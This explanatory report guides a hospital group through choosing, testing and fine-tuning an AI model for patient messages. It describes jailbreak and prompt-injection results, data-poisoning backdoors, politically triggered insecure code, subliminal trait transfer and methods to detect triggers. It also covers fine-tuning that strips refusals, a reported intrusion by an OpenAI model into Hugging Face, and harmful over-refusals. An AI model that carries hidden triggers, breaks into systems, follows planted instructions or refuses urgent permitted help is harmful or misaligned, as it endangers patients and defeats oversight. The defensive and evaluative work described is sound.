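Outside evaluators can correct some of this self-reporting. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published a series of evaluations of downloadable Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The hospital would face this second problem if its assistant could look up appointments and somebody hid an instruction in a message.

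CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 shows best how its method works. It ran the model on nine benchmarks in five domains, including two that are not public, and combined the results using a technique from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 at 800 on its published scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested two months.

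A single number for ability hides a lot of variation, as some of the separate scores show:

| Benchmark (per cent correct) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 32 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 41 | 78 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 73 | 81 |
| Science olympiad and research problems (FrontierScience) | 74 | 74 | 79 |
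| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 87 | 96 |

The gap is very large for hacking but quite small for science, and a hospital assistant needs no hacking skills. None of the five domains covers medicine, let alone messages from worried patients. Private testers cover some of what is missing. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page, for example, ranks the model 29th of 95 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but 61st of 101 on a programming test.

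Readers have good reason to ask whether CAISI is impartial. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the announcement of the 2025 results quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The same evaluation counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, a test that can't reveal an American political slant.

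The national interest probably affects which models CAISI evaluates and which results it headlines more than it affects the scores. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4's results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also publishes results that favour Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. So the hospital shouldn't expect every Chinese model to have the security failures found in particular models in 2025.

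A harder problem is that outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private tests, which include PortBench. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions, but it also means readers have to trust CAISI where the gap is among the widest. In the table, DeepSeek's score falls from 74 on the public software test to 44 on PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini's falls by almost exactly as much. PortBench may therefore just be harder for models of that standard, rather than DeepSeek having prepared for the public test.

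*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, offers a partial check by a second government, though an allied one. It covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But The Wire China reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 took first place on a widely watched programming leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. A hospital that looked at only one of these results would badly misjudge the model.

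CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it warns that the same model might give different results through a company's interface, especially on security. It tested the American models' refusals with their developers' outside filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards Z.ai had trained into its weights. This is not a fair comparison of the models themselves, but it is close to the one a hospital needs when choosing between a paid interface and bare weights.

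Language can also change a model's behaviour. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. Few patients will ask about politics, but this difference is a good reason to test the assistant in every language they use.

These reports also go out of date quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and by late September Hedlin was listing GLM 5.3 among the leading open models.

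### Testing the shortlist

The hospital should now have two or three candidates. It could take 300 past messages, remove the names, and include more than the usual share of dangerous ones. Clinicians would then grade each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. (Looking for hidden behaviour takes different tests.)

A sample of that size is enough to spot a clearly worse model, but it can't show that the better one is safe. If a model gives a bad answer with probability p, the probability of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n. So even if all 300 answers were good, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 a day. To rule out more than one bad answer in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 good ones in a row, drawn from its ordinary mix of messages. Grading them at three minutes each would take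 150 hours, so it makes sense to do this only for the winning model.

### The case for each offer

A paid interface is the easiest to start with. Suppose each message uses 1,500 tokens of input, including the instructions and any information sheet, and 300 tokens of output. At the prices CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini, 10,000 messages a day would cost about $25, or $9,000 a year. If the model reasoned at length and produced ten times the output, the annual cost would be about $53,000. The hospital would also get the developer's filters and wouldn't need anyone on call to restart a server at night.

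The main argument against using a hosted model is that somebody else can cut off access to it. According to Lawfare, which covers law and national security, the US government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time in June 2026, banning Fable 5, and later reversed the decision. Within days of the ban, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. A hospital outside the United States would have to take this risk seriously.

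Once a hospital has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall its copy. Running the model locally also keeps patients' messages in-house. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares the choice between downloadable and hosted models to owning versus renting, and suggests that hospitals could run small models locally for sensitive data and use larger systems for harder tasks. Its author works for Reflection, which signed an open letter in favour of open weights, but the suggestion is sensible.

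Owning the weights can also help with unwanted refusals, like the one faced by the parent whose toddler has swallowed paracetamol. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model.

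If the hospital chooses a model with open weights, it has to supply every filter itself. This should worry it more than the common objection that users can strip out the safeguards. That is a danger to the public, but it matters much less to the hospital, which controls its own copy.

With a fully open model, somebody could search the training data for the source of bad advice, such as the answer about blood thinners, or check whether it includes the questions in a medical benchmark. But searching trillions of tokens takes skills that the hospital doesn't have, and requiring a fully open model leaves fewer to choose from. Such a model would suit a hospital that works with a university department.

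If the law lets patients' messages go to an outside company, this hospital should probably start with a paid interface and keep a tested downloadable model in reserve. Otherwise, a mid-sized downloadable model on rented machines within the country is the better choice. A fully open model would be worth choosing if it did about as well as the others in the clinicians' test.

### Where choice runs out

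All this assumes that the hospital has a real choice of suppliers. Three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of paid interfaces in live products, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited in the World Economic Forum article. By contrast, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many developers' models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. The two figures cover different customers, and a hospital probably has more in common with the companies in Menlo's estimate.

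There are also fewer independent models than brand names. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, and Rio de Janeiro's city government built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, as Lawfare notes. This matters if the hospital uses a second model to check the first model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that each model gets one message in a thousand wrong. If their errors are independent, both will fail on the same message about once every 100 days. If half of each model's errors come from a shared ancestor, both will fail on the same message about five times a day. Chae and colleagues show that developers rarely disclose such ancestry, but did not measure how many errors related models share.

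Another consideration is how hard it would be to switch to a different model later. Another Lawfare article compares China's free models to the subsidised telecoms equipment it once supplied abroad, and argues that weights are useless without the technology around them. According to the article, Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier to regain a strong position in its own network. A hospital could switch more easily, because it can reuse its test messages and its 50,000 training examples, and running the fine-tuning again costs about $50 for a small model. But it would have to rewrite instructions that staff had tuned to the old model's quirks, and grade another 3,000 answers. The hospital can reduce the work of switching by making sure from the start that its software can send messages to more than one model.

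Developers may also stop releasing weights, and most of the capable open models come from one country, China. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) said that month that Beijing had not decided anything, but advised readers to stop assuming that every future release would be open. By October, Beijing had announced draft export controls. In its introduction to the commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS describes them as a potential shift in China's long support for open models.

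The hospital might not be affected for some time. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep releasing basic models freely, to review the most advanced ones for security, and to restrict only the most sensitive to domestic use. A basic model could well be enough for an assistant that explains how to prepare for a scan. Whatever Beijing decides, the hospital will still have the weights it has already downloaded, although their medical knowledge will become more outdated every year.

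## Testing for behaviour inherited from the base model

The hospital group learns from the clinicians' blind grading which candidate model answers patients best, but it learns much less about what else came with the weights. Some inherited behaviours, meaning those that come from the base model and not from the hospital's own work, are obvious at once, like the refusal to answer the parent whose toddler had swallowed paracetamol. Others appear only when a message mentions a certain subject or contains a certain phrase.

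Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 practitioners, and compared their concerns with 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Most developers knew the risks well, but they often took inadequate precautions while preparing a project and selecting a model, which is when it is easiest to reject one.

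### The order of the tests

The hospital should first test the complete assistant on ordinary work by having it answer a random sample of past messages, with its instructions and information sheets in place.

The hospital then tests its own risk cases separately, because a random sample contains too few of them. Clinicians might write 200 messages about overdoses, chest pain, pregnancy and self-harm, in every language their patients use. They should send each message to the model about five times, because its answers can vary, and they should count a harmful refusal as a failure.

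The hospital then gives the same messages and instructions to a second base model, preferably from an unrelated developer. If both models give the same wrong advice about fasting before a scan, the mistake is probably in the hospital's own information sheet. If only one does, the mistake probably came with that model. To judge which model is worse, the hospital needs to compare only the messages that one model gets wrong and the other gets right. Suppose the first model alone gets eight messages wrong and the second alone gets one wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

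None of these tests needs the weights, so a customer of a paid interface can run them all. The last step is to search for behaviour that appears only under a particular trigger. A customer can do part of that search through the interface, but most of the specialised tools need the weights.

### What 3,000 good answers prove

The hospital wants the winning model to give 3,000 good answers in a row. This would show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, which still allows up to ten bad answers a day. Good models can easily fail this test. A model that gives one bad answer in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26 per cent chance of giving at least one in 3,000. The hospital could instead grade 4,750 answers and allow one bad one, which gives the same assurance and would pass the good model 92 per cent of the time. At three minutes an answer, the extra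 grading would take about 88 hours. The hospital must choose its plan before it starts. If it grades the extra answers only after seeing a failure, it gives bad models a second chance, and its confidence drops from 95 to about 92 per cent.

The calculation assumes that clinicians recognise every bad answer. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to 0.125 per cent, or 12 to 13 bad answers a day. It also assumes that the sample resembles the messages the assistant will receive. A sample from October, for example, will contain few questions about hay fever.

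The average can also hide a problem that affects one group. If 5 per cent of messages are in Polish, the sample contains about 150 of them, and 150 good answers put the failure rate in Polish only somewhere below 2 per cent. Polish speakers send 500 messages a day, so all ten possible daily failures could affect them.

A rare trigger escapes the test almost completely. Let q be the share of messages that contain the trigger, a the failure rate without it, and b the failure rate with it. The overall failure rate is then

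p = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose one message in 100,000 contains the trigger, and the model always fails on those messages. This adds only 0.001 percentage points to p. There is a 97 per cent chance that the 3,000 test messages don't include the trigger, but in use it would come up about once every ten days. If the trigger is a phrase that no patient would write by accident, no sample of past messages, however large, will contain it. The assistant would fail only when somebody who knew the phrase typed it.

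### Planted triggers

Someone who can get text into a model's training data may be able to plant such a phrase. Researchers call the resulting behaviour a backdoor and the altered data poisoned. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got more training data, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers poisoned each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They measured how much less predictable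 the model's text became when the phrase was present.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The hospital should therefore control who can edit its own 50,000 training examples.

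These experiments don't show that an attacker could plant a working trigger in a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the trigger slowly weakened. Kimi K3 also has over 200 times as many weights as the largest model they tested. And it may be easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to do something an attacker would want, such as disclose other patients' appointments. But the hospital can't assume that a huge dataset makes a few hundred bad documents harmless.

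### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A trigger can probably also arise unintentionally. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics politically sensitive in China.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the standing instructions. Some versions named a kind of customer, such as a healthcare provider, and some added a place or group, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. None of these details was relevant to the task. The researchers sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model, and used another model to score the code for security. In a sample of 85 answers, the scoring model agreed with a human reviewer on whether the code was vulnerable in 91 per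 cent of cases.

When the prompt included no added details, 19 per cent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable. This rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is closer to 43 per cent.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable programs and about 48. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3 per cent of comparisons, so a few of the 120 versions would probably differ that much from the baseline even if their wording had no effect. It is more convincing that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. The refusals are clearer evidence still, because DeepSeek-R1 refused to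 write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals. CrowdStrike does not know why the code got worse. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things generally.

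CrowdStrike also found much the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. A hospital that chose this model because it was built on Llama could inherit behaviour from DeepSeek's model as well as Meta's.

The hospital can copy the method however it accesses the model. It could take 50 medical questions and vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the patient's name, religion, home town or insurer. At about $25 per 10,000 messages, generating 30,250 answers would cost about $76. Clinicians would need 1,500 hours to grade them all, so the hospital would have to use a model to grade them and check a sample of its scores by hand.

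The hospital would also need more answers than CrowdStrike did, because CrowdStrike was testing for a change in a much more common problem: nearly a fifth of the programs were vulnerable to begin with. If 1 per cent of the assistant's answers are bad and some detail raises this to 1.5 per cent, the hospital would need nearly 8,000 answers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Scoring answers from 1 to 5, instead of just good or bad, should reduce that number.

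### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Models can also pick up traits from training data that contains no visible sign of them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student then named owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction showed no such increase.

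van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and tried it with politicians, actors and chess moves. In the most striking case, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a model from the French company Mistral. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Reading the data would not have given the trait away, because a classifier trained to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did hardly better than guessing.

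An explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They compared the teacher's internal activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference:

v_teacher = average of (activations with the instruction − activations without it)

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the trait passes only between models that share a base. For example, adding the direction from a model called OLMo made that model worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher.

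Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additions to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of medium size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on keeping the standing instructions used in training. One Qwen student named wolves in 50 per cent of answers with those instructions and 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training.

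This should not reassure the hospital much. It would probably use LoRA because it is cheap, and it would naturally train and run the assistant with the same instructions. The hospital is protected because nurses wrote its 50,000 replies. If it bought extra examples written by a model that shared a base with the assistant, a trait could pass to the assistant. Hopkins and colleagues call such links "hidden interactions", because they lie further up the supply chain than the adopter can see.

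The hospital also can't test only for the trait the teacher is known to have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 colour preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and found that a student could pick up a different preference more strongly than the one its teacher had. The hospital should therefore run its full set of risk cases on the fine-tuned model, even if the new examples concern only appointments.

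### Searching for hidden triggers

The tests so far require the hospital to guess which subjects or traits to check, but with the weights it can also look for triggers it hasn't thought of. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses several common signs of poisoning. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner first extracts memorised text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable they make its answer. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

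*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms. If those models were typical, a clean scan would cut the odds of a planted trigger to about an eighth. But they were test models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and a real attacker might hide a trigger more carefully. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it may miss triggers that depend on context.

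Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for suspicious subjects instead of phrases. They take a clean public model and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. The clean model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour, but not behaviour that those prompts never set off. The researchers then give both models a new prompt x and add up the mismatch over all the layers:

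score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(rₗ, sₗ))

Here rₗ and sₗ are the two models' activations at layer l, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

One test scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A hospital could use this method to notice, for instance, that questions about one company's drugs score unusually high, and then examine those answers more closely.

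The method ranked relevant groups well above chance in all eight backdoored models, but gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in DeepSeek-7B. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers had deliberately placed a few of the groups close to a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects.

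Khilar searches for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions:

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores

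This correction is essential because even two unrelated clean versions rank the tokens in much the same order. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained models to keep this score low, the method failed and the triggers still worked perfectly.

The hospital could use this method to check a third party's medical version of Llama, but not Llama itself, because the subtraction would cancel out a trigger that was already in the base model.

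Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an adopter has a clean model for comparison. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion weights, and assumes only that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about. Three automated methods of searching for the trigger found only ordinary jailbreaks. A simpler method, which tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts each, ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases.

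However, they had put the real trigger on the list, which a hospital could not do. Trying that many tokens takes 3.6 million answers, which would cost about $9,000 at the earlier price. This search would also miss a trigger that has no special wording. One type of model in the benchmark turned hostile whenever a particular person came up, and an assistant could be biased against a drug in the same way.

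Ordinary benchmarks are little help in detecting backdoors. The backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 per cent of the clean versions'. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10 per cent, and Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts. But the hospital would need a clean version of the same model for comparison.

Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can build into the weights a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. These proofs apply only to attackers who construct the weights directly, not to those who can only poison the training data.

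Someone who finds a trigger may not be able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning many of those features off rarely stopped the switch. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the components that respond to such triggers also handle ordinary French and German, so removing them might damage the model's normal use of those languages. If the hospital finds a trigger before adoption, it should choose another model.

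The table compares the tests:

| Test | Needs the weights? | What else it needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | No | At least 150 hours of grading | Anything rare |
| The hospital's own risk cases | No | Clinicians to write them | Risks nobody thought of |
| Comparison with a second base model | No | A model with different ancestors | Faults the two models share |
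| Changing irrelevant details | No | A list of subjects to try | Subjects not on the list |
| Trying tokens one by one | No | A known behaviour to look for, and millions of answers | Longer phrases and triggers without special wording |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | Nothing | Triggers with varied responses |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes | A clean model and a short training run | Meaningless phrases |
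| Subtracting weights (Khilar) | Yes | The trusted base and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Anything already in the base |

### What the hospital must take on trust

The hospital can establish roughly how often its assistant fails on messages like those it already receives, and how the assistant handles the risks its clinicians thought of. If the hospital has the weights, it can also scan them for fixed trigger phrases. It can't establish that the model has no hidden trigger, so it depends on the developer to have collected the data carefully and controlled who could change it. If the hospital uses the model through a paid interface, it also has to trust that somebody has scanned the weights and that the developer hasn't changed the model since the hospital tested it.

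The hospital would have to take less on trust if it could see some of the developer's records. The most useful would be the list of source models and synthetic data that Chae and colleagues want on a safety card. With that list, the hospital could choose a comparison model with different ancestors and check whether a supplier's synthetic examples came from a related model.

Records of the training data should show where it came from, how the developer filtered it, and who could alter it afterwards. A searchable copy of the data would be better still, because if a scanner turned up a suspicious phrase, a search would quickly show its source. Nobody could find 250 poisoned documents among billions without knowing what to look for.

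The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital could use it to check that it had downloaded the same model the developer tested, but not that the model was free of poisoning. The developer could also release copies from earlier stages of training for outside testers to compare with the final model, although a copy made after the poisoning would contain the same trigger.

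Finally, the hospital should ask for the results of the developer's search for triggers, including how many deliberately planted triggers the same search found in test models. Without that number, the hospital can't tell whether a search that finds no triggers is evidence that there are none. For a paid model, the hospital can't repeat the search itself, so an outside evaluator with access to the weights would have to confirm the result.

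## Changing the model by further training

Suppose the hospital group has downloaded a model with 10 billion weights and tested it. The answers are mostly sound, but they are too long, use the American name for paracetamol, and rarely mention the group's nurse line. The group should first try to fix this by changing the model's instructions. If that doesn't work, or if the instructions grow so long that they slow every answer, it can fine-tune the model on its 50,000 past exchanges. The training is cheap, but it may also change behaviour the group didn't intend to change.

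### How fine-tuning works

Each training example pairs a patient's message, x, with the reply a nurse sent, y. As in pre-training, the program adjusts the weights to make each successive token more probable, but here only the tokens of the nurse's reply count. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes the quantity that the program tries to reduce as

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for the weights and π_θ(y | x) for the probability of the whole reply. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total for its reply, while a token with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11.

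This formula includes nothing about refusals, so if the examples never show a nurse declining to help forge a prescription, the training does nothing to preserve the model's tendency to decline such requests.

In full fine-tuning, the program may adjust every weight. It also has to store several working numbers for each one, so a model with 10 billion weights typically needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, twice what an H100 chip holds. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs far less because it trains only small additions to the original weights. For each matrix of weights, W, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

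W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts filled with zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA at rank r trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices, two of which are smaller than this. Adding rank-16 adapters to all of them means training 13.6 million numbers, equal to 0.17 per cent of the model's 8 billion weights. The adapters fit in a file of about 27 megabytes, and the hospital can detach them at any time to get the original model back.

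### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

In hosted fine-tuning, the developer runs the training and decides what customers may adjust. At OpenAI, the customer picks a base model from a short list, uploads examples, and can set a few numbers, such as how many times the training goes through the examples. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. OpenAI saves copies of the model from the last three passes, so the customer can use an earlier one if the model has begun to memorise the examples.

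OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and nobody will be able to start a new training job from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. The retirement date for GPT-4.1 nano, one of the three models it offered for supervised fine-tuning, was 23 October 2026, six months after the announcement. A hospital that had built its assistant on that model would have had those six months to choose a new base model and repeat all its tests.

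Microsoft, which offers hosted fine-tuning on its cloud, screens the training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. These checks could catch a serious mistake, but they could also block legitimate training. One of Microsoft's sample error messages lists self-harm among the categories that made a job fail, and the hospital's data might well be flagged for a nurse's careful reply to a suicidal patient.

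With downloaded weights, the hospital can choose its own training method, mix in its own safety examples and keep every intermediate copy of the model, but it has to do all the checking itself. Hosted fine-tuning also carries risks. Stanford HAI (2024) argued that closed models that customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open models than the policy debate assumed.

### What further training does well

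Fine-tuning is good for teaching a model tone, length, layout and the routine steps of a task. OpenAI reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100 examples. Microsoft, which uses LoRA for its hosted service, points out that a fine-tuned model needs fewer instructions and examples in each prompt. If the hospital cut 1,000 tokens of instructions from every message, its model would process 10 million fewer tokens a day. Cursor showed that further training with far more computation can make a model much better at a whole class of tasks.

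But further training is a poor way to teach a model facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that a model learned examples containing new facts more slowly than those consistent with what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it also made up more answers to other questions. The hospital should therefore keep looking up its preparation sheets rather than training the model on them.

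Training a model on medical material doesn't reliably make it safer for patients. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 questions from real patients. Three AI judges checked the answers for six kinds of risky language, such as telling a patient to stop taking a drug, and rated from 0 to 5 how much harm would follow if the patient acted on it. The models' average scores ranged from 1.24 to 1.43, with no clear difference between the two groups.

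The medical models did differ from their general counterparts in the kinds of risk they posed. Two of them, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, made more overconfident statements but gave less risky advice about high-alert drugs such as insulin. However, the judges agreed least on these two categories, and Doshi compared OpenBioLLM with a general model that had a different base. The result is firmer for the third medical model, Med42, which its developers trained on clinical instructions. It gave patients less risky dosing advice without becoming more overconfident.

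*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Even training aimed directly at safety may improve it only slightly. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports about 3 to 5 per cent less unsafe behaviour under attack than in the base model.

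### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues (2023) provided the first well-known evidence that fine-tuning can remove safeguards, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, they explain that fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that this cost $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The models then complied with kinds of harmful request that the examples had not included. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) concludes that the risk extends to any model that people can fine-tune, whether or not they can download it.

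The hospital does not intend to train on harmful examples, so the more important result for an organisation like this was that ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less than harmful examples did.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a much larger scale. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They used five harmless datasets: three of instructions with helpful answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of school maths problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). Each run used only 1,600 examples. They then sent every model 288 harmful requests and had another model judge whether each reply complied.

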